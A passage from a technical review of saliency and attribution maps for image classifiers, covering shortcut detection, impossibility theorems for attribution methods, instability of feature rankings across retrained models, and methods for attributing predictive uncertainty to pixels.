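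Casper's argument is strongest against looking at maps one by one. *RoentMod* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, notes that heatmaps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical classifiers, but only after experts reviewed large sets of them by hand. An expert who has to review thousands of maps might do just as well reviewing the X-rays directly.

Recent work therefore tends to follow SpRAy in summarising many maps at once. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions over meaningful parts of each image, tabulates them for the dataset, and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small share of images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces errors back to regions of the training images. In its test with a planted patch, the maps concentrated more on the patch as it became more common in training, as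 expected if the maps reflect what the model learned.

Summaries can also help with cues that people can't see. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, though clinicians generally can't say which features indicate it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* tests whether a classifier for Alzheimer's disease uses sex as a shortcut. It trains two more networks, one to recognise the disease from data balanced by sex and one to predict sex, then ranks the regions of the brain by average attribution for each of the three networks. If the original classifier's ranking is more similar to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the original classifier has probably learned the shortcut. The user still has to suspect sex in advance, but doesn't have to know what it looks like on a scan.

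## What attribution scores cannot determine about a model

In the watermark experiment, the maps gave watermarks high attributions whether or not the network had learned to treat them as evidence of a dog. Better methods of the same kind may not fix this, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than guessing at some simple questions about how a classifier responds when a feature changes.

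### Three models with the same attribution

Suppose an image has only one pixel. Its value is 1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 2 (white), and the baseline is black. Three different classifiers could give this image the same score:

| Score function | Black (0) | Slightly darker (0.9) | The image (1) | Slightly brighter (1.1) | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
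| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

Brightening the pixel raises the first score, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Yet integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the pixel an attribution of 1 in all three cases. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1 − 0, and there is only one pixel.

Real images have many pixels, so the theorem also requires linearity, which means that when a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of the simpler models' attributions. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's attribution depends only on that pixel's function. Replacing one pixel's function with any of the three in the table would leave the whole map unchanged.

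### Why the map is no better than a coin

Suppose a person uses the map to judge whether brightening the pixel would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the person's success with two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when the true answer is no. In medicine these are averages over patients, but in the theorem each is the probability for the worst model in the class.

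For any complete and linear method, and any rule that turns its attributions into answers, they proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the table, all three models have an attribution of 1, so a person who sees the attribution answers "yes" with the same probability p for each. The person is right with probability p about the first model and 1 − p about the third, so sensitivity is at most p and specificity is at most 1 − p. Someone who ignored the map and answered "yes" at random with probability p would do just as well. For example, a rule that is right 90% of the time about every rising model must be wrong at least 90% of the time about some model that doesn't rise.

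The proof assumes that the baseline, or some of the baselines if the method uses many, lies outside the range of changes in question. Otherwise the three functions could not differ near the image and still agree at both ends. The proof also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain such functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since a network with ReLUs computes piecewise linear functions.

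The theorem limits what people can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Such methods exist, and integrated gradients is one of them. Others sometimes describe the theorem as a stronger result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, take it to mean that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### What could get round the theorem

The attribution of 1 in the table correctly shows that turning the pixel black would lower the score by 1 in all three models. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, any complete and linear method gives each pixel an attribution equal to the effect of turning it black. This attribution doesn't show how nudging the pixel would change the score. Although occlusion isn't complete in general, it has the same limitation here because it also compares only the scores with the original pixel and with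 a black one.

The theorem concerns the worst model, but trained networks aren't arbitrary functions, so knowing something about the network could rule out the worst cases. If the score could never change by more than 1 per unit of brightness, only the first function would be possible between 0 and 1, and you could tell from the attribution what happens when the pixel gets darker. A looser limit of 3 per unit would allow all three functions. Knowing that a brighter pixel never lowers the score would rule out the third function but not the second.

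Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks. On questions about individual pixels, all the methods they tried performed close to random guessing, so the theorem's negative result isn't limited to specially constructed functions. But a single pixel rarely has much effect on a photograph's score, and few people use a map to learn about one pixel, so these experiments are weaker evidence against using maps to judge whole regions.

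Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for groups of features, so adding up the attributions in a region doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose x in the table is the average brightness of a dog's face instead of one pixel. The attributions of the face's pixels then sum to 1 in all three models, and you can't tell from that total whether brightening the face would help.

### Gradients and direct queries

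The plain gradient is different for each of the three models (last column of the table). It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It measures exactly how the model's output changes when the pixel changes by a tiny amount.

The gradient is reliable only for tiny changes to an image, and how tiny depends on how quickly the score's slope changes. If the slope at the image is g and changes by at most L per unit of brightness, the gradient correctly predicts whether the score rises or falls for any change smaller than 2|g|/L. In a ReLU network the slope can jump, so this guarantee holds only up to the nearest jump. Smilkov and colleagues found slopes that changed sharply between images that looked identical to a person, which suggests that the nearest jump is often very close. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to the effect of visible changes, such as removing a watermark.

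Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, a person can test whether brightening a pixel raises the score by brightening it and running the classifier again. Two runs are enough to distinguish the three models in the table.

If the question covers a range of changes, the person can try a random sample of them. When a tenth of the possible changes to a region would lower the score, 29 random changes have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Testing 29 changes often takes no more computation than a single integrated gradients map, and the result is easier to interpret. The changed images may still be unnatural, but the person can at least choose changes that make sense, such as painting over a tag with the surrounding background.

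Direct queries are impractical when nobody knows where to look, because there are too many possible regions to test. A map can help narrow these to a few, as it did with the tag in the horse photographs.

### Why useful advice can't always be stable

Another common task is recourse, which means finding a change that would give a person a better result. Fokkema et al. (2023) proved that no attribution method can both always point to a change that works and be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attributions.

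A model with one feature shows the conflict. Suppose the score is x², a person needs a score of at least 1, and they can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.1, they can reach the required score only by increasing x, because decreasing it gets them to −0.9 at best, where the score is 0.81, and at x = −0.1 they can reach it only by decreasing x. The attribution must therefore be positive just above zero and negative just below it. If it changes smoothly, it must be 0 at x = 0, so it indicates no direction there, even though changing x by 1 in either direction would reach the required score.

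Fokkema and co-authors give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. A method could avoid the problem by returning several attributions for the same input. At x = 0, it could then report that both left and right work. For an image, it would show two maps where a single map would have to leave out an alternative.

### Correlated features and rankings

Attributions can also mislead people about the data. In the earlier example, the model adds x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is the target minus unrelated noise and x₂ is that noise. If the target is 1 and the noise is 0.4, then x₁ is 0.6. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂, although x₂ by itself carries no information about the target. Haufe and colleagues list proofs that LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation also give importance to variables like x₂, which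 are called suppressors. Defining Shapley values by averaging over similar inputs, instead of filling in a baseline, doesn't prevent this.

The suppressor x₂ is useful to the model because it is correlated with x₁. Correlation causes a different problem when someone trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings that order features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. They proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can meet all three of these requirements:

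- The ranking is faithful, meaning that it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is higher.
- The ranking is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model trained on the data.
- The ranking decides every pair, so it has no ties.

Caraker and colleagues call the last requirement completeness, but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score. (They also misdescribe Bilodeau's theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist.)

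A ranking of features by importance cannot be faithful, stable and free of ties when good classifiers differ in which features they rely on more. Suppose one good classifier relies more on a dog's face and another more on its tail. A ranking without ties must put one of them first, say the face. If the ranking is stable, the face also comes first for the second classifier. But a faithful ranking for the second classifier must put the tail first, which is a contradiction.

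The only difficult step is the premise that good models rank the two features in opposite orders, which statisticians call the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues show that this property holds if the features are interchangeable in the data and the class of models allows them to be swapped. Swapping the two inputs of any model that gives them unequal attributions produces a new model that is just as accurate on average but has the attributions reversed.

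The proof doesn't use correlation between features, but correlation allows models with very different weights to have nearly the same error. In a linear model with two features of variance 1 and correlation ρ, moving an amount d of weight from one feature to the other, starting from the best weights, raises the mean squared error by 2(1 − ρ)d². The increase is 2d² when the features are uncorrelated, but only 0.04d² when their correlation is 0.98. Training then only weakly favors one division of the weight over another, so which feature gets more depends largely on chance.

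### What the machine-checked proof establishes

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. AI agents wrote most of the 305 theorems and lemmas in the formal version. The checking exposed two contradictions in the original axioms, which the team corrected. The main theorem uses none of the remaining 16 axioms and depends only on the Rashomon property.

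The theorem is certain, but users still have to check whether its premise holds for their own models. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in importance in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In a set of loan records, a pair with a correlation of 0.86 never swapped, because one feature contributed about three times as much as the other. Frequent reversals seem to require both high correlation and similar importance.

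It is less clear how similar the features have to be. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, one of the paper's simulations gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives 0%. The problem is still common in practice. The team trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, and in 52 of the datasets at least one correlated pair had a reversal rate above 10%.

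### Averaging, and what the average explains

Their remedy, DASH, gives up the requirement to decide every pair. It trains M models, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the evidence doesn't separate two features. Averages almost never tie exactly, so the user calculates

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

and treats the pair as tied if Z is below 1.96. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals within correlated groups from 48% to below 1%. In another simulation at the same correlation, the reduction was from 18.7% to 3.7%.

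On the harder breast tumour data, the reversal rate for the two size measurements was 45% with one model, 45% with averages over ten models and 30% with averages over 25. The paper reports 0% for averages over 50, but this is probably an artefact. There were only 50 models, so unless some were counted twice, every average over 50 was the same. The paper's own formula predicts a rate of about 14% at that size, and about 120 models would be needed to reach 5%.

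Averaging attributions over retrained models also produces a ranking that describes the group rather than the model in use. Caraker and colleagues argue that auditing one model for reliance on a protected attribute can amount to a coin flip, because retraining may reverse the result. That is a good reason not to apply the result to the next version of the model, but a weak reason not to audit the current version, whose attributions don't change unless someone retrains it. For debugging a deployed model, their paper recommends reporting that model's own attributions, with a warning that they may be unstable.

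### From columns in a table to neighbouring pixels

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, where a column such as "tumour area" means the same thing in every row. In images, the same pixel position may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. But the four-line proof also works for a single photograph if that photograph's attributions replace overall importance. The premise is then that two good networks rank the same two pixels in opposite orders.

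Researchers have often observed this kind of disagreement, so for images the theorem mostly states a known problem precisely. The maps that Woerl and colleagues compared across training runs differed so much that many pixels must have changed places in the ranking. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of networks trained from different random starts. Heart recordings resemble images in that neighbouring measurements are strongly correlated. No single ranking can match the maps of two networks that disagree in this way.

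The argument that disagreement is inevitable doesn't carry over so easily. It requires that swapping two of a model's inputs produce another model of the same class. This is true of a fully connected network, because swapping the weights attached to the two inputs has the same effect. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it generally can't reproduce the effect of swapping two neighbouring pixels. Photographs aren't symmetric in this way either, since each pixel's value is also related to those of its other neighbours.

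The paper's numerical predictions carry over even less well. Its simplest formula for boosted trees, models built from many small decision trees, predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.95, the model uses one about ten times as often as the other. In the paper's own simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth.

The team's closest model to an image classifier was a set of boosted trees that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 64 pixels. Of the 2,016 pairs of pixels, 572 (28%) were unstable. The Z statistic predicted reversals much less well here than on the other datasets, which the team attributes to the many pixels with almost no importance.

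Neural networks may be less stable than trees. On the breast tumour data, 380 of 435 pairs were unstable for small neural networks, compared with 162 for boosted trees. Recalculating the attributions of one fixed network 20 times produced only 47 unstable pairs, so most of the instability came from retraining, not from errors in estimating Shapley values.

In an image, a patch of neighbouring pixels corresponds to a group of tied features. Caraker and colleagues advise users to report the total attribution for a group of correlated features and to treat the order within it as arbitrary. On a saliency map, this would mean reporting one number for a dog's ear and ignoring which of its pixels is brightest. Users would still need to check whether that number is stable, because networks from different training runs can also highlight different parts of the dog.

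## How uncertainty maps are computed and tested

Networks from different training runs disagree about both the answer and which pixels matter. Disagreement about the answer is part of predictive uncertainty, which uncertainty attribution methods trace to pixels. Other methods map explanation uncertainty, the disagreement about which pixels matter. The two kinds of map can look identical but mean different things. Most of these maps start from the same gradients and relevance scores as saliency maps.

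### Measuring the uncertainty

The most direct way to get several answers about an image is to train several networks from different random starts, which together are called a deep ensemble. Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. It switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and if developers leave it on afterward, each run gives a slightly different answer.

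The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose two networks have to choose between "cat" and "dog", and they give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. But each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The total therefore splits into two parts:

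1 bit (total) = 0.47 bits (aleatoric) + 0.53 bits (epistemic)

The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' individual uncertainties, and the epistemic part comes from the disagreement between them. If both networks had output 0.5, the total would again be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. The epistemic part can be too low when the networks make the same mistake. If both give "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a fox, the total is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero, although neither network has learned about foxes.

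In segmentation, this calculation gives a value for each pixel, as in Kendall and Gal's maps. A classifier gives one set of probabilities for the whole image, so its entropy is a single number. An attribution method then has to estimate how much each pixel contributes to that number.

### Why ordinary saliency methods struggle

Any method that works on a class score will also run on the entropy, but the results can be poor. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to the probability p is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is 0 when p is 0.5. The gradient map of total uncertainty is therefore blank when a classifier is exactly undecided, as with the two networks above, whose average is 0.5. Close to 0.5 the slopes are tiny, but the usual rescaling makes them look as bright as larger ones.

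Integrated gradients needs a different baseline for uncertainty than for a class score. A good baseline for a class score is an image on which the network's output is neutral, but for uncertainty it should be an image the network classifies confidently, because the attributions sum to the image's entropy minus the baseline's. If the entropy is 0.8 bits for a photograph and 1 bit for a black baseline image, the attributions sum to −0.2 bits. The map then explains why the network is less uncertain about the photograph than about the black image, not why it is uncertain about the photograph.

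### Changing the image until the classifier is sure

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) search for a similar image that the classifier is sure about. In this method, developed by Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, the user first trains a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short code while the other turns codes back into images. The search then has four steps:

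1. Compress the uncertain image into a code.
2. Turn the code back into an image and measure the classifier's uncertainty about it.
3. Add a penalty for each pixel's distance from the original image.
4. Adjust the code to lower this sum, and return to step 2, for at most 35 rounds.

The map shows the difference between the final image and the original. CLUE squares the differences and keeps their signs, which makes the autoencoder's small errors less visible.

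CLUE's search adjusts the code because changing the pixels directly can lower a classifier's uncertainty without making the image clearer. In one example, a step along the gradient of the uncertainty covered a digit in what looked like noise, whereas CLUE redrew the digit's lower part.

A CLUE map shows how much each pixel changed, which may differ from how much it contributed to the uncertainty. If the new image of a shirt has a clearer collar and slightly brighter sleeves, the map marks both, even if only the collar affected the uncertainty. Searches that start from slightly different codes can also end at different images, which Antorán and colleagues use to show several alternative explanations.

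"Getting a CLUE" tests its method on artificial data whose true uncertainty is known. The researchers trained a separate generative model on real data, sampled new data from it, and trained a classifier on the samples. They could then check whether a CLUE had removed real ambiguity or had only exploited a weakness in the classifier. This is a good test for someone who wants to improve the data, but it doesn't quite test faithfulness. A map would fail even if it correctly showed that the classifier's uncertainty depended on a meaningless quirk.

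### A path of realistic images

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, combine this search with integrated gradients. They first look for a code whose image resembles the original, belongs to the same predicted class and has almost no uncertainty, and they use that image as the baseline. They then find a second code that reproduces the original as closely as possible and move in a straight line from the first code to the second, turning each point into an image. On handwritten digits, a clear digit gradually becomes the ambiguous one. A short straight path through pixel space then connects the last image to the original.

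Each pixel's attribution is

attrᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the original image. The attributions sum to almost the whole entropy, because the baseline's entropy is close to zero. Negative attributions mark pixels that reduce the uncertainty.

The map can be misleading when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it classifies a 9 as a 4 with a probability of 0.55. The baseline has to keep the predicted class, so it will be a clear 4 with an open top. The map will probably attribute the uncertainty to the stroke that closes the loop. A reader could mistake this stroke for a defect in the image, although it is the best evidence that the digit is a 9.

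To compare methods, Perez and colleagues blurred pixels in order of their contribution to the uncertainty and recorded, at each step, the largest reduction in entropy so far. The table shows the reduction at the 5% point of the curve, whose scale is the image's approximate information content. The first two tasks use small grey pictures, and the others use photographs of faces.

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Smiles | Bags under eyes |
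|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, plain baseline | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.076 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline from the search | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.176 | 0.153 |
| Path through the autoencoder | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.173 |
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| LIME | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

A better baseline accounts for all of the improvement on digits and clothes. The realistic path helps only with faces, most clearly for smiles, where it nearly doubles the reduction.

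The curve records the largest reduction in uncertainty so far, so a map that only increases the classifier's uncertainty scores 0 instead of a negative number. Perez and colleagues also warn that the scores depend heavily on the strength of the blur. They tuned it separately for each task, and a much stronger blur made every method score worse.

### Passing the uncertainty backwards

UA-Backprop, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither an autoencoder nor a search. It divides the uncertainty in three steps:

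1. Each class contributes its own term to the entropy, so the method assigns that amount to the class. In the earlier example, "cat" and "dog" each get half of the 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.
2. In every network of the ensemble, it divides each class's amount among the class scores, in proportions that add up to 1. Most of it should go to the score of the same class.
3. It computes an ordinary saliency map for each class score, makes the values positive and rescales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies each map by the amount its class score received, adds up the maps for each network, and averages over the networks.

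For step 3, the team uses FullGrad, which combines gradient times input with similar terms for the network's biases.

The attributions sum exactly to the uncertainty because of the rescaling in step 3. This completeness doesn't show that they are in the right place. Replacing the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, rescaled in the same way, would give the same sum.

The result is a weighted average of ordinary saliency maps. If a network gives similar probabilities to 3 and 8, the map is likely to highlight strokes that support either answer, including strokes the two digits share. Wang and colleagues also require every attribution to be positive because, they argue, imperfections in the data add to the uncertainty. The map therefore can't show that a cat's ears make the classifier more certain.

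Researchers tested the epistemic maps by blurring up to 2% or 5% of the pixels in highly uncertain images from four datasets. They left out aleatoric maps because blurring tends to increase aleatoric uncertainty. For each image, they searched for the blur strength that reduced uncertainty most, so the scores describe the best case. UA-Backprop had the highest average reduction in uncertainty, 0.607, compared with 0.581 for blur integrated gradients, 0.541 for the plain gradient and 0.394 for CLUE. But it came first in only one of the eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10 photographs with up to 5% of the pixels blurred, it scored 0.848 and blur integrated gradients scored 0.971.

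The team also used the maps to guide the training of new networks on small sets of images. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% without maps to 51.4% with UA-Backprop, and to 49.7% with plain gradients. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the network learning to ignore the background and misleading regions, but their formula suggests that the new networks put more emphasis on the pixels to which the maps attributed more of the uncertainty. A pixel with rescaled attribution M gets the extra weight M(1 − M), which increases with M up to ½, and nearly all pixels are far below ½ because the rescaled attributions add up to 1. The higher accuracy therefore suggests that the pixels with higher attributions were informative.

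### Learning which regions to blur

A 2024 method by Wang, Biswas and Ji, in *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations*, makes the reduction of uncertainty its direct goal. It looks for the mask M that minimises

U((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x̂) + λ‖M‖

where U is the uncertainty and x̂ is a blurred copy of the image x. The mask is 1 where the blurred copy replaces the image and 0 elsewhere, and the second term penalises large masks. The method uses blur because blacking out a region nearly always increases the uncertainty, even when the region is the source of the problem.

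The mask consists of segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines objects and their parts. Each segment has a probability of belonging to the mask. The method samples masks, measures the uncertainty, and adjusts the probabilities and the strength of the blur. This process typically takes 100 to 300 passes through the ensemble. The final probabilities show how much each segment matters.

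Wang, Biswas and Ji tested this by replacing a square patch of each test image with a patch from a training image. They kept the 500 images per dataset whose uncertainty rose most. The table shows how often the best-scoring square on each map overlapped the replaced patch by more than half of their combined area. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and PartImageNet contains larger photographs.

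| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.054 | 0.180 | 0.065 |
| UA-Backprop | 0.178 | 0.258 | 0.695 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.306 | 0.340 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP with SAM segments | 0.670 | 0.794 | 0.280 |
| Learned mask with SAM segments | 0.700 | 0.830 | 0.635 |

On the small images, most of the learned mask's advantage comes from SAM. Without SAM, a basic version of the mask scored 0.294 on CIFAR-10, and adding SAM's segments raised this to 0.638. SAM has no access to the classifier, but a square from another photograph probably has visible edges that SAM can outline. The method still has to choose the right segment, so the test is still informative, but a real source of uncertainty, such as an odd posture, may have no outline. On PartImageNet, UA-Backprop found the patch more often, without using any segments.

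The researchers also altered the top-ranked pixels in uncertain images that had no planted defect. Here they built the mask from single pixels, so that all methods could rank them. They either blurred the chosen pixels or used gradient descent to set them to whatever values made the ensemble most certain. These are the average reductions in uncertainty on three datasets:

| Ranking of pixels | Gradient descent | Blurring |
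|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.738 | 0.184 |
| UA-Backprop | 0.646 | 0.210 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.770 | 0.452 |
| Occlusion | 0.587 | 0.528 |
| Learned mask | 0.884 | 0.743 |

The plain gradient scores much better than occlusion in the first column and much worse in the second. The learned mask scores best in both, but the second column measures what the mask is optimised for. The first column may be a weak test of any ranking, because on CIFAR-10 changing about ten pixels removed 88.5% of the uncertainty even when the plain gradient chose them. Changing ten random pixels might remove nearly as much, but the comparison doesn't include a random ranking.

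### Covariances of attributions

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) measure uncertainty by the variance of the networks' outputs instead of by entropy. The variance measures only disagreement between networks, so it is zero when two networks both output 0.5.

Their method computes an ordinary attribution map for each network, for example with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), then calculates how the attributions vary together across the ensemble. This gives a matrix with a variance for every pixel and a covariance for every pair of pixels. If each network's attributions sum to its output, all the entries of the matrix sum to the variance of the output.

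Two small examples show why the covariances matter. In each, two networks attribute their output to two pixels:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First network's attributions | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Second network's attributions | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Outputs | 4, 4 | 6, 2 |
| Variance of each pixel's attribution | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Covariance of the two attributions | −1 | 1 |
| Variance of the output | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |

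In example 1, the networks give different attributions but the same prediction. The negative covariance cancels the variances, so the predictive uncertainty is zero. In example 2, the predictions differ too. A map of explanation uncertainty is the same for both examples because it shows only the variance of each attribution. Someone who mistook it for a map of predictive uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the prediction in example 1 is uncertain.

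The full matrix is too big to display. It has about 2.5 billion entries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so Bley and colleagues summarise it in two ways. The diagonal map keeps only the variances and is therefore a map of explanation uncertainty. The marginal map adds each pixel's covariances with all the other pixels to its variance. It gives (0, 0) in example 1 and (2, 2) in example 2, which sum to the correct totals.

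Surprisingly, the diagonal map did better in their tests. They used seven datasets of tabular and time-series data, such as house prices and wine quality, and removed features in order of their attributions while recording how fast the variance fell. The average areas under the curve for ensembles of ten networks, where lower is better, were:

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| LRP covariances, diagonal | 0.269 |
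| LRP covariances, marginal | 0.284 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 0.333 |
| Gradient of the variance | 0.482 |

Bley and colleagues suggest that covariances become unreliable once several features are missing. Another possible reason is that they tested only the 100 most uncertain examples in each dataset. The output variance is large for these examples, so their attributions can't have cancelled completely, unlike those in example 1. The diagonal map may therefore be a reasonable guide when the networks are known to disagree, but a poor one when they agree. Its lead over plain LRP is also small.

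The evidence for images comes from an experiment in which the team trained five networks to classify photographs of celebrities' faces as male or female, leaving out all pictures of people in glasses. They then trained copies of the networks further with the missing pictures, and selected the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most. The diagonal maps of the original networks highlighted the glasses, and those of the retrained networks highlighted them much less. The same happened with hats. This is fairly good evidence that the maps depend on what the networks have learned, because an edge detector would also outline the glasses, but its output wouldn't change after retraining.

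### Mapping the spread of the attributions

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Bykov, Höhne and colleagues draw 100 sets of weights from a network whose weights follow a probability distribution, compute a map for each set, and take percentiles at every pixel. The 5th percentile, which they call the intersection, is positive only where about 95% of the networks give a positive attribution. The 95th percentile, which they call the union, also shows pixels that have a high attribution in only a few networks.

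Researchers also average the maps. For gradients and integrated gradients, the result is exactly the map of the ensemble's average score, so it is a faithful summary if the ensemble itself makes the predictions. But an average can hide different strategies among the models. Bykov and colleagues grouped the sampled maps for one picture of trousers and found seven clusters.

They evaluated the maps on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, where only the digit determines the label. The table shows the results for an ensemble of 100 networks. The first score is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen background pixel. The second is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the digit.

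| Map | Digit pixel ranks higher | Share on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The few pixels that nearly all the networks mark as positive are almost always on the digit. But this result depends on how the networks are sampled. With another approximation to the Bayesian network, the 5th percentile's share was 0.78, less than the 0.85 for an ordinary single map.

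In the first column, the 5th percentile ranks digit pixels far below the background, the 95th ranks them far above it, and the average doesn't separate the two. This would happen if a digit pixel's attribution were strongly positive in some networks and strongly negative in others, while the background stayed close to zero. If so, the 95th percentile's high score comes from disagreement between networks about the digit pixels, and a user shouldn't read its bright pixels as strong evidence for the class.

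Bykov and colleagues compared maps for images of lung tissue with the cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The first score was 0.65 for an ordinary map, 0.61 for the 5th percentile and 0.72 for the 95th. They suggest using low percentiles to find the most likely areas of cancer and high ones for screening, where missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. These scores give some support for using high percentiles in screening, though they varied a great deal between images (standard deviation about 0.17).

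### Low spread shows agreement

*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* uses a simpler method, which computes a saliency map for each network or dropout run and then takes each pixel's mean μ and standard deviation σ across the maps. The coefficient of variation, σ/μ, is high when a pixel's attribution varies a lot relative to its mean. The paper tests four ways of sampling networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of facial expressions. It finds less uncertainty with guided backpropagation than with integrated gradients, and concludes that guided backpropagation's explanations are highly confident.

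The low spread is a poor reason to trust guided backpropagation. Its maps largely reproduce the input image, so networks that had learned quite different things could still give similar maps. An edge detector would have zero spread for every ensemble, because its output depends only on the image.

The paper's own deletion and insertion tests don't show a clear advantage for guided backpropagation either. They remove or restore pixels in order of either the mean or the standard deviation. Averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the results for ensembles were:

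| Order of pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Guided backpropagation, standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, standard deviation | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Guided backpropagation does better on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. For both methods, ranking pixels by how much their attributions vary works about as well as ranking them by the attributions themselves, probably because large attributions also vary more in absolute terms. A bright pixel on a standard deviation map may therefore mean only that the pixel has a large attribution.

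Dividing by the mean is supposed to correct for this, but it creates problems when attributions can be negative. If two networks give a pixel attributions of 3 and 1, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the ratio is 0.5. If they give it 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the ratio is undefined. If they give it −1 and −3, the ratio is −0.5, which makes no sense as an amount of uncertainty.

Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, turn the same ratio into a "risk map" for surgeons. Their networks identify three types of brain tumour from microscope images taken during surgery or from removed tissue. The team runs each network ten times with dropout, using Grad-CAM and related methods, and shows the surgeon the mean map beside the risk map. Surgeons should trust a highlighted area only if its risk is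 low.

Averaging raised Grad-CAM's combined score from 76.6 to 77.7 with one network and from 29.3 to 48.0 with another. The score is higher when the saliency map is compact, when the classifier's confidence holds up with only the highlighted pixels remaining, and when the map changes little if the method runs again on those pixels. Averaging didn't improve the score for Score-CAM, a related method that masks parts of the image. These scores are for the mean map only, and Roddan and colleagues judged the risk map by eye.

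They note that areas of low risk match areas of high attribution, and take this as a sign of precision. But the formula makes this match likely, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean attribution. If the standard deviation were 0.1 everywhere, a pixel with a mean attribution of 1 would have a risk of 0.1, and one with a mean of 0.1 would have a risk of 1. The risk map would then be an inverted saliency map and would give the surgeon no new information.

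Dropout can also understate the spread, because all ten maps come from thinned versions of one trained network. They can't show how much retraining the network from different starting weights would change the map.

Even a low spread across separately trained networks shows only that they agree. When Bykov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the horse photographs, the source tag in the corner stayed bright at the 5th percentile. The map correctly showed that the classifier relied on the tag, and the agreement helped confirm this shortcut. But a user would be wrong to read "95% of networks agree" as a sign that the tag was a sound reason to answer "horse."

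### Faults inherited from the underlying attributions

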